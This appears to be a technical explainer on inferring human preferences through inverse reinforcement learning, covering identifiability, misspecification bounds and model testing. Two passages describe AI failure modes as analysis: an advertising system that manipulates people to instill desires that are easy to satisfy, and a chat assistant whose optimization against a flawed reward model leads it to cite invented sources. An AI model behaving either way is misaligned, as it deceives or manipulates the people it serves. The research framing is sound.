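The possible damage is large. A policy's *regret* is how much less it earns than the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. If R is the reward function that allows the greatest regret, the AI's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, because the AI's own return appears once with each sign and cancels. That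 gap is the greatest possible regret, so at least one of the two regrets is half of it or more.

If one option is worth 1 and the other −1, and the AI doesn't know which is which, its regret can be as high as 2. Choosing by coin toss still leaves an expected regret of 1. The theorem doesn't show that this worst case is likely, but nothing in the behavior rules it out.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

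The degenerate pairs look contrived, so a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. The standard formal version measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by running its planner on its reward, which takes one short extra instruction.
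2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits.
4. The reversed pair needs only two added minus signs, so its length is close to that of the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible pair is probably much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Much of this information goes beyond what the policy contains, because people disagree about which choices are mistakes. In a 1984 study, for example, American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture,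 but their first three steps don't depend on it. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, the degenerate pairs would be almost as short.

How close depends on the programming language. The same program can be longer in one language than in another by any amount, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like negation and "take the highest" have short programs. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

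This leaves a gap in the argument, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a trivial ten-bit difference in length changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Simplicity could therefore strongly favor either the sensible pair or the reversed one, depending on the language used to describe them. Choosing a language because it gives sensible answers would build in the judgment that simplicity was supposed to replace.

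Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair is still just as simple, and so are the other two if the planner can read the reward's program. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a learner could then use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

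Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation can supply. They hope that a few minimal ones would be enough for the learner to infer the rest from data.

### The lunches with unlimited data

The canteen example has the same problem, in a model that researchers might use. We can learn only the total pull toward cake from the lunches, which is 0.405 for someone who takes cake on 60% of days. Cake could be worth 0.405 more than salad with no temptation, or 1.095 less with a temptation of 1.5. Any other split that adds up to 0.405 also fits.

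Watching the person order the evening before may not settle which explanation is right, even though the two models disagree there. If the person then orders cake 25% of the time, as the temptation model predicts, at least three explanations still predict both percentages exactly.

| Explanation | Cake's worth at the counter | Cake's worth ordered ahead | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | −1.095 | −1.095 | 1.5 toward cake at the counter |
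| Changing taste | 0.405 | −1.095 | None |
| Excessive virtue | 0.405 | 0.405 | 1.5 toward salad when ordering ahead |

If the first explanation is right, an assistant should help the person avoid the counter. If the second is right, it should follow each choice as the person makes it. If the third is right, it should suggest cake even when the person asks for salad the evening before. Observing the person in a third setting would help choose between these explanations only if the learner assumed that the rewards or the biases stay fixed across settings. Like the greedy pair, the second explanation can fit any new observation because it gives each situation its own reward.

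Most people would choose the first explanation, probably because they know what temptation is like and believe that people often judge their own interests better from a distance. That belief is a normative assumption that may well be right, but it doesn't come from the orders.

### Narrower families of planners

The learner doesn't have to consider every possible planner. Assuming Boltzmann choice with a positive β rules out the indifferent and reversed pairs. Shah and colleagues' planner network, which started close to optimal, made a weaker assumption of the same kind. Armstrong and Mindermann welcome that approach and place it in the large space between assuming noisy rationality and assuming only simplicity. But a family of planners wide enough to include temptation is already wide enough to allow the ambiguity at the counter.

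Another proposal is to treat people as making the best use of limited thinking time, so that many apparent biases become sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely hard to carry out, and they reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a planner in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each demonstrator, the developer states only the most that their behavior could fall short of the best return. The learner keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. With several demonstrators, it keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the limits. Kim and colleagues call these the *feasible reward set*.

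In the lunch example, a declared limit of 0.2 on the average loss per lunch means that cake can be worth at most 0.5 more than salad, because the person forgoes that difference on 40% of days. Salad can be worth at most 0.33 more than cake, because the person forgoes that difference on the other 60%. This limit rules out the temptation explanation, under which the person loses an average of 0.66 per lunch. A limit of 0.7 allows both explanations. The lunch choices can't determine which limit is right, so the declared limit serves as a normative assumption. It is at least explicit, and in some jobs a supervisor could estimate it.

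Kim and colleagues prove that the set never grows as demonstrators are added. It can approach the set an optimal demonstrator would give even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided their mistakes are varied enough and the limits are correct and nearly exact. The researchers also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method converge to a wrong reward while their own error bound becomes arbitrarily small. A reward function that assigns everything the same value still satisfies any limit, because nobody can fall short of it. That reward function is useless, so the learner needs a further rule for choosing within the set.

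### Judgments about mistakes

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement is consistent with the theorem. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond both simplicity and what they observe. If so, an AI could try to learn those assumptions from people's judgments.

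The person in the canteen might say, "I wish I hadn't taken the cake." This favors weak will over the other two explanations, but only if the learner assumes that such remarks are usually sincere and correct. Speech is behavior, so a complete policy already includes everything the person would say. A planner that makes someone say the opposite of what they want fits the remark just as well. But the assumption that people are usually right about their own mistakes is modest, and far easier to accept than a full list of biases.

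Its weakness is that the judgments vary. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 about a well-known puzzle of choice under risk, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also fail to notice some of their own biases. What an AI learned from such judgments would depend on whom it asked, and perhaps on the order in which it asked them.

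A learner could also look at how a decision comes about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The decision procedure differs between the two cases, so somebody who could read Alice's might tell them apart. They would first have to know what each part of the procedure stands for, which is hard to work out when the procedure is in a human brain.

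### Whether there is a fixed preference to find

All of this assumes that the person has one reward function, even if nobody can identify it. Some of the evidence Armstrong and Mindermann cite for the difficulty of the task also casts doubt on that assumption. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for ordinary goods. A learner can treat this as a bias and look for the price each person would have named without it, but that price may not have existed until somebody asked. What people say they value can also depend on the order of the questions, and some of the ratings Ghafouri and colleagues examined seemed to be made up on the spot.

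The evidence supports a limited version of this objection. An irrelevant number can change what someone will pay for wine, but nothing here suggests it could make them prefer a car crash to a scrape. Many strong preferences are probably stable enough to infer, but there may be no settled answer about finer ones.

The objection is more serious when an AI can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they like it. The purchases fit this conclusion if the buyers are rational and now want the product, but they also fit if the advertisement overrode the buyers' judgment without changing what they want. Even if the system gives the first explanation only a small probability, it may gain by advertising, because it can choose to instill a desire that is very easy to satisfy. To prevent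 this, someone has to decide whether the person's preferences from before or after the advertisement count.

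## Estimating how model error becomes error in the learned objective

Even after someone has decided which of a person's preferences count, the likelihood model will still be somewhat wrong. It gives wrong probabilities for the person's choices, so the learner infers a wrong reward from those choices, and an AI that optimizes that reward may act badly. How accurate the model has to be depends on whether small errors stay small from one step to the next, and researchers have proved both encouraging and discouraging results about this.

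### An error at the canteen, stage by stage

Suppose someone values salad 1.1 more than cake, but seeing the cake adds a temptation that the learner's Boltzmann model leaves out. With β = 1 and unlimited observations of the person's lunch choices, the learner infers the difference in reward that reproduces those choices. Its error in that difference therefore equals the size of the temptation.

| Temptation | Person takes cake | Model's prediction from the true values | Divergence | Inferred worth of cake over salad | Loss per lunch |
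|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 25.0% | 0.001 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 47.5% | 25.0% | 0.12 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 59.9% | 25.0% | 0.27 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The fourth column is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the real probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability the model assigns to a given the person's true reward. The divergence is zero only if p and q are identical, and it is infinite if the person sometimes takes an action to which the model assigns zero probability.

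The learner can't calculate this number from the lunches because q depends on the true reward. It fits the data perfectly in all three rows, so it can't detect the error from the fit either.

The error in the learned reward grows steadily with the temptation, but the loss stays at zero until the inferred difference in reward between the options changes sign. After that, an assistant ordering lunch chooses the wrong lunch every time.

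### Measuring the distance between two rewards

With only two options, the error in the reward is a single number. Larger problems require a measure of distance between reward functions, and the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 10 can produce a large distance without changing any decision. If all the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs reverses every decision, yet the distance is small.

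*STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances that avoid this. The name is short for "standardised reward comparison", and the standard version has three steps:

1. Remove the parts of each reward function that can't affect how policies rank, which are potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Rescale what is left to length 1.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The answer is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. For someone who faces the same choice of lunches every day, the first step just subtracts the average reward. Suppose cake, salad and soup are truly worth 2, 1 and 0:

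| Inferred rewards for cake, salad, soup | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 15, 5 | 27.4 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same STARC distance, although an assistant using the rewards 2, 0, 1 would still order the right lunch. STARC covers every change of policy that doesn't lower the inferred reward, including changes between suboptimal policies. With 2, 0, 1, the assistant would accept soup in place of a coin toss between cake and salad, which loses 1.5 out of a possible 2. With 1, 2, 0, it would accept a coin toss between salad and soup in place of cake, which also loses 1.5.

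Skalse and Abate prove that this link to losses is general. In a given environment, the worst such loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. They also prove that any other distance that bounds this loss from above and below in the same way equals the STARC distance up to constant factors.

### An error designed to do harm

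Hong and colleagues measured reward error by the ordinary squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the reward function. They began with a discouraging theorem for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behavior is as close to the model as you like, in every state and under every reward. The recorded actions are that person's most probable ones, yet the inferred parameters are wrong by about half the largest possible distance or more. (The paper states this for the squared distance, but the argument supports only a quarter there.)

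A dial that runs from 0 to 1 illustrates the construction. The learner sees the person land on one setting, 1, and infers that they like high settings. In fact the person likes settings near 0, but they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to land in a tiny interval around 1. If that interval is a quadrillionth of the dial, they land in it less than once in a million tries. The divergence is therefore below 0.00002, even though the learner's conclusion is almost as wrong as it could be.

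This construction is a weak reason to worry about real people. The quirk has to occur exactly where the data happen to fall, and the recorded setting is "most probable" only because every other setting on the dial is even less likely. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their main result is more encouraging. If the model is *strongly log-concave*, then on average over data sets

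squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, forms a single hill that curves downward everywhere. The number c is the least amount of curvature.

With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps. Let F(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model assigns to the person's actions when the reward parameters are θ.

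1. The learner picks the θ with the highest F. Because F curves by at least c, the true parameters score lower than this peak by at least c/2 times the squared error.
2. The gap in F between the inferred and true parameters equals the divergence at the true parameters minus the divergence at the inferred ones.
3. A divergence is never negative, so the gap is at most the divergence at the true parameters, which is D.

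Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model. That helps because a developer can examine the model's formula but not the person's.

At the canteen, c is p × (1 − p) for the most one-sided choice the learner considers possible. If the rewards of cake and salad differ by at most 2, c is 0.105 and 2/c is 19. The bound limits the errors in the three rows of the first table to 0.14, 1.5 and 2.3, while the actual errors are 0.1, 1 and 1.5. If the difference could be as large as 5, 2/c rises to about 300, and the limit for the last row becomes 9, which is nearly the whole range from −5 to 5. When someone is almost certain to choose one option, a change in its reward hardly affects their behavior, so a small error in the model can correspond to a large error in the reward.

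### When log-concavity fails

Log-concavity sounds natural because someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. For a single Boltzmann choice where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the log-probability has at most one peak.

Planning can violate the condition because the value of an action depends on the best of several continuations. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which moving up is the best action when a parameter θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. This could happen if moving up leads to a choice between two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, while another direction leads to a prize worth 6. At β = 1, a person would then move up 88% of the time whether θ is 2 or 8.

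The likelihood then has two equally high peaks. If the learner sees only this first move, the slightest error in the model, even one no adversary chose, can determine which peak is higher and shift the inferred θ by 6. Seeing which way the person turns at the fork would resolve the ambiguity, so the danger depends on how much of the behavior the learner observes.

Skalse and Abate object that log-concavity is an opaque condition and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it typically holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who relies on the bound when the condition fails could unknowingly get a catastrophically wrong reward.

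### What a bound of 80 is worth

To apply the theorem, a developer also needs to know the divergence. Hong and colleagues bound it for a person whose only mistake is a false belief about what actions do:

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and real probabilities of what happens next. Believing that an action works 90% of the time when it works 85% of the time gives a Δ of 0.1. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is

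2 × 4 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 80

The number this formula gives is too large to be useful. With these rewards, the causal-entropy model never gives an action a probability below about exp(−21.4), so the divergence can't exceed 21.4 however false the person's beliefs are. The formula gives a tighter limit only when Δ is below 0.027. It also limits only the divergence, which the developer still has to multiply by 2/c to get the squared error in the reward.

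The form of the bound is more useful than its size. The bound is proportional to Δ, so at a fixed discount factor there is no point at which a slightly false belief suddenly causes a large divergence. A similar formula covers short-sighted people, and for the same actions and rewards it gives a bound of 40 if the person's discount factor is 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9.

### Tests in grids and Lunar Lander

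Since the bounds are so loose, the experiments are better evidence of how large the errors usually are. Hong and colleagues used three 8 × 4 grids in which a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Lava lay along the way, and on 30% of moves the person slipped in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or was short-sighted. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, between 1 and 4.

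In all three grids, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward. The same false belief about slipping caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, but it also caused a larger divergence there. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief.

In *Lunar Lander*, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strong the thrusters were or hadn't finished learning to fly. The results followed the same pattern.

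The researchers also collected flights from 10 people, who generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model started as a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the human policy. As they did, the inferred position became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the inference.

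These tests favored the learner in two ways. It had to infer only one number, within fixed limits, so many of the ways a reward can go wrong were absent. The model also improved by moving straight toward the right answer, whereas a developer who adds one bias to a model and leaves out another may not be moving it closer to the truth. The tests do show that ordinary biases need not behave like the quirk on the dial.

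### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which model errors are harmless. They assumed the learner knows the person's whole policy, and counted an error as harmless if the inferred reward still ranked all policies correctly or, by a weaker standard, had the correct optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Ranks all policies correctly | Has the right best policies |
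|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Only if the error is in β | If the best actions are always the most probable |
| Causal entropy | Only if the error is in the noise level | In some further cases, with no simple description |
| Optimal choice | Never | Never |

The Boltzmann model tolerates so little error because it can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. It sets each action's Q to the logarithm of its probability, divided by β, so every difference in probability becomes a difference in value. The ranking is correct only if the person's probabilities have the Boltzmann form for some β, which may vary with what the person values.

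Suppose cake, salad and soup are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a person who takes cake 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. At β = 1, the learner infers rewards of 2.08, 0 and 0. Cake still has the highest reward, so an assistant would correctly order it. But when the cake runs out, the inferred rewards don't favor salad over soup. The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0.26.

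The optimality model is more fragile because it assumes that the actions a person takes are the best ones and that all others are worse. If the person takes a worse action, or never takes one of the best ones, the inferred set of best actions changes.

These theorems require exact agreement, so even a tiny error in the ranking is a failure. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but they left the question open.

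### Small errors in discounting and dynamics

Skalse and Abate (2024) found a worse result than they expected, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer paper proves that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how actions work, the STARC distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below any limit under 0.5. The distance between 2, 1, 0 and 1, 2, 0 in the lunch example is 0.5.

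The bus station example also applies when the learner is wrong about the discount factor. A traveler who discounts by 0.9 per step can go straight home, worth 1, or make a detour through the station, worth 0. If the learner assumes 0.89, rewards of −178 for entering the station and +200 for leaving it one step later fit the traveler's choices, because they cancel out. At 0.9, the same rewards make the detour worth 2, so an assistant that plans with the correct discount factor would send the traveler through the station.

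Errors about how actions work can do similar damage. If the learner assumes that a floor is never slippery, the person's behavior gives it no evidence about how much they like or dislike slipping, so a reward of 1,000 for slipping fits that behavior as well as any other value. If people actually slip on 1% of steps on that floor, that reward adds an unsupported expected bonus of 10 to each step.

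Both examples need extreme rewards. If no reward in the station example could exceed 10 in size, the error in the discount factor could make the detour look better by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate note that some restrictions on the reward function rule out these examples. For instance, if the reward depends only on the state and action, the learner can't assign a separate reward to slipping. These restrictions help only if the person's true reward also satisfies them.

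They also prove that in any model where probabilities change smoothly with the reward, as they do in the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the person's behavior can move the inferred reward by nearly the maximum STARC distance. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues directly. At β = 1, someone who values cake 0.01 more than salad chooses cake 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less chooses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

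### How both results can be true

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions and measure error differently.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A set of parameters with one best fit | Every reward function |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| Condition on the model | Strong log-concavity | Very weak conditions |
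| What they describe | The average over data sets | The worst reward that fits |

In the cake example, the squared error that Hong and colleagues use would be 0.0004, while the STARC distance would be 1. The STARC distance is large because it measures the loss relative to what is at stake, and the assistant gets the whole decision wrong. But the decision is worth only 0.01 per lunch, so for that person the squared error is the better guide to how much harm results. The STARC distance would matter more if the same small difference affected a very large number of decisions, or if the learner later rescaled the reward and combined it with other people's.

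Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum size for rewards isn't enough. A reward function can be large solely because of potential shaping, which has no effect on behavior, while the part that determines the ranking is tiny. The minimum would have to apply to that part.

The station example falls outside Hong and colleagues' theorem because it violates the other assumption, that there is a single best fit. Countless combinations of rewards for entering and leaving the station fit equally well, so the likelihood is flat in that direction, its curvature c is zero, and 2/c is infinite. Skalse and Abate criticize the assumption as false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues deliberately set this issue aside to study errors in the model separately from the ambiguity that remains even when the model is correct.

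Together, the results favor reward functions with few parameters, each kept within reasonable limits and constrained by the data. Under those conditions, the error in the learned reward can stay small if the error in the behavior model is small. A neural network that scores every possible situation doesn't meet these conditions, and neither set of results gives a useful guarantee for it.

### From a small reward error to a bad policy

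Even an inferred reward that is nearly right on the data can produce a bad policy. Hong and colleagues don't bound the performance of the final policy, because there is always an environment that magnifies small differences between the true and inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2022 result showing that, for any two reward functions, some change of policy improves one and worsens the other, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

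Optimization tends to find such changes. Suppose 99.9% of a chat assistant's answers are ordinary ones worth about 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 0.1% cite an invented source and are worth −5, but the reward model scores them 5 because they look impressive. Its average error is only 0.01, and it puts the better answer first in 99.8% of random pairs.

A developer then trains the assistant on these scores, with the usual penalty for departing from its original behavior. The formula for the best policy under that penalty gives:

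| Weight of the penalty | Answers with an invented source | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| No penalty | 100% | 5.0 | −5.0 |

The score rises in every row while the true worth falls. The original test was accurate for the answers the assistant gave before training, but training changed those answers.

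A low enough average error rules this out. If every kind of answer makes up at least a share m of the test data and the average error is e, then choosing the answer with the highest score loses at most e/m. This is because the AI chooses wrongly only if its errors on the chosen answer and the best answer add up to at least the difference in their true worth, and each of those errors has a weight of at least m in the average. In the example, the limit is 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, and the actual loss is 6. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001.

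Fluri and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2024. A low enough error on the data guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow a very bad one. They also showed that similar problems remain when training penalizes departures from the original policy. For a language model, the guarantee is practically impossible to achieve, because almost every possible answer makes up close to none of the data. The average error therefore matters less than whether the data include the kinds of answers that training will make common.

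More coverage doesn't help if the likelihood model is wrong about what the judgments mean. In Marklund and colleagues' ladder example, the learner wrongly treats people's approval of progress as a reward, no matter how often the ladder appears in the data.

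## Testing a likelihood model and guarding against its errors

More data of the same kind can't repair a wrong likelihood model, so developers have to test the model before relying on it. Psychologists also test their models of people's choices in experiments, and *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) sets out a procedure that developers can borrow. Developers have to go further than most psychologists, because a model that describes people's choices well may still lead an AI to infer the wrong values from them.

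### Writing down rival models

The developer starts with several plausible likelihood models. Wilson and Collins warn against strawmen and advise fitting the rival models as carefully as the favorite. A useful checklist is the three things that Steinhardt and Evans say a model can easily get wrong about people: what they were able to do, what they knew, and what they were planning in the long term. For example, if someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a model that doesn't account for forgetting might infer that they like resetting them.

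The models should also include influences on behavior that researchers aren't trying to measure. In one of Wilson and Collins's simulations, simulated people choosing between two slot machines had a bias toward the left one. Fitting a model without this bias gave inaccurate estimates of both β and how fast they learned, and adding the bias made both estimates much more accurate. Raters of chat answers may similarly favor whichever answer appears first.

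A model that nobody writes down can't win any of the later comparisons.

### Simulating people and checking recovery

For each model, the developer simulates people with known reward functions, generates their choices, and tries to recover the reward functions from those choices. If this fails, either the code has a bug or the planned dataset is too small. Except in experiments that assign people a goal, this is the only step where anyone can check inferred values against true ones.

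Parameter recovery may work only within a certain range. In Wilson and Collins's simulations, 1,000 choices were enough to estimate β well between 1 and 10, but not outside that range. Very high βs are hard to tell apart because they all produce almost identical behavior.

The developer then fits every model to every simulated group and records which fits best. Wilson and Collins did this with five models of slot-machine players. When choices were noisy, the most complex model fit best on data it had generated only 30% of the time, but when it did fit best, there was a 97% chance that it had generated the data. The model of random clicking always fit best on its own data. But when it fit best, there was only a 54% chance that the player was clicking at random, because noisy players of other kinds often looked random too.

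It also helps to simulate people under one model and infer their rewards under another, as Freedman and colleagues did with wrong choice sets. This shows which mistakes would do the most harm and so are most worth testing for. All these simulations are a best case, because real people are more complicated than any of the models.

### Comparing predictions on held-out choices

Next, the developer fits the models to some of the real choices and scores their predictions of the rest. The developer needs to hold data back because a model with one parameter for every choice would fit those choices perfectly without being able to predict new ones. The scores only rank the models on the list, and the best of them may still be poor.

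The held-out choices should come from different situations than the choices used to fit the models. Holding out some of the canteen lunches wouldn't help, because both models predict the same share of cake at the counter. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on predictions closely tied to the reward. For the person who does a boring task for 99 days, one such prediction is whether they would take a shortcut to the goal.

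A high score can also mean only that someone is easy to predict. Wilson and Collins simulated two learners who had to find out which of three buttons gave a reward for each of three pictures. One learner ignored the pictures. A model that used the pictures predicted this learner's choices better than those of the learner who did use them, because the first learner was less noisy. The mismatch appeared only when Wilson and Collins ran the fitted model on its own and it learned the task too well. The best-scoring model should therefore also be tested on generating behavior by itself, which Centaur did poorly.

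### Ordering lunch a week ahead

If the models still fit equally well, the developer needs data from a situation where their predictions differ. At the canteen, ordering a week ahead should remove the temptation, so the temptation model predicts that 25% of orders will be cake, while the plain Boltzmann model still predicts 60%.

Simulation shows in advance how much each kind of data would help. The table gives the chance that the correct model fits better.

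| The person really follows | Any number of counter lunches | Ten advance orders | Twenty advance orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain model | 50% | 83% | 94% |
| The temptation model | 50% | 92% | 96% |

Suppose the person then orders ten lunches ahead and chooses cake three times. The probabilities of this record are

temptation model: 0.25³ × 0.75⁷ = 0.00209

plain model: 0.6³ × 0.4⁷ = 0.00035

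The orders are about 5.9 times as likely under the temptation model as under the other model. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the temptation model now has a probability of about 86%.

This calculation uses forecasts from both models based on only the first ten lunches. If the developer refits the models to all twenty meals, the plain model can predict 45% cake in both settings, and the ratio falls to 2.4 to 1. Ten orders are therefore enough to favor temptation as the explanation, but not to confirm it.

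The advance orders also have to come from the same person as the orders they are compared with. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available records are snapshots of many people, which are little help in learning how any one of them changes. If the canteen compared customers who order ahead with customers who don't, a lower share of cake among the advance orders might only mean that people who prefer salad are more likely to order ahead.

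Larian and colleagues automated a related choice for robots. Their algorithm picks environments that rule out different reward functions, then picks low-effort, informative feedback within each one. In simulation, this led to much smaller losses in new environments than spreading the same budget evenly. But the algorithm assumes the Boltzmann model throughout, so it does not choose data to test whether that model is wrong.

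### What the advance orders leave to judgment

Even a thousand advance orders wouldn't rule out the possibility that people's tastes really change at the counter, or that they choose too virtuously when ordering ahead. Anyone who treats the advance orders as the better guide is making a value judgment that what people want for themselves ahead of time should count for more than what they want with the cake in front of them.

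That seems reasonable for someone who regrets the cake afterwards. It is less convincing for someone who orders salad because they feel they ought to, and who can't know a week ahead how hungry they will be. The assistant can ask which of the two choices the person wants it to follow, and most people would probably agree that the answer settles the matter. Accepting the answer is also a value judgment, though a much less controversial one.

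### When no available reward explains the behavior

Some errors become visible only when the system is in use. The clearest warning is a human choice that the model treats as impossible. Freedman and colleagues say a robot that observes such a choice should fall back on a safe default policy.

A fall in the estimated β is a subtler warning. If a robot's reward functions leave out what a person cares about, the person's behavior looks careless under all of them, and a low β fits best. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues turned this into a test in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). They fixed the overall size of the reward weights, so that a change in the reward's scale couldn't offset a change in β, and had the robot infer the weights and β together.

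Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could explain their movements only by efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have this feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
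| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights, and a very low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that people wanted to avoid the laptop, with a high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, but right from all twelve |

The third row shows an error that the test missed. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot had an explanation that fit well but was wrong. In the last row, the robot expected the cup to drop straight to the table and stay there, but people lowered it gradually.

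For physical corrections, the robot needed an answer within moments, so Bobu and colleagues estimated β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2λ × (|push|² − |least push|²))

Here k is the number of joints, λ is how much people mind the effort, and the least push is the weakest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone turning a cup upright may also lower the arm slightly. A much weaker push would have been enough to lower the arm that far, so β is low and the robot learns less from the push.

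Another twelve people each gave one correction, and β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. In a final study, twelve more people corrected the robot while it learned. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly less regret than keeping β fixed, and people noticed fewer unwanted changes. The two methods did about equally well when the robot had the feature. The tasks were simple, and the researchers showed participants the path to teach.

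A low β doesn't show what is missing from the model. As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, it also can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't follow the Boltzmann model. A high β is only weak evidence that the model is right. Someone who drinks instant coffee every morning because the espresso machine is broken looks like someone who consistently prefers instant. A flexible reward model can nearly always fit some reward to the behavior, so a low β may appear only after a lot of varied data. This is a serious problem for language models, whose reward models are extremely flexible.

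### Asking further questions

Once a robot suspects that it has missed something, it can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β:

P(t) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(t))

Here φᵢ(t) is how much of feature i the trajectory t contains, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behavior, so someone who doesn't care about the laptop demonstrates the same way as someone who cares but is busy keeping the cup upright.

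The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It then names the feature it is unsure about and requests more demonstrations. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered rewards significantly better than random requests did.

Repeating demonstrations is tiring, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot offer comparisons instead. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and asks about the neglected ones. Across 20 simulated set-ups, the resulting reward was 13% better than with standard questions after five questions and 11% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%.

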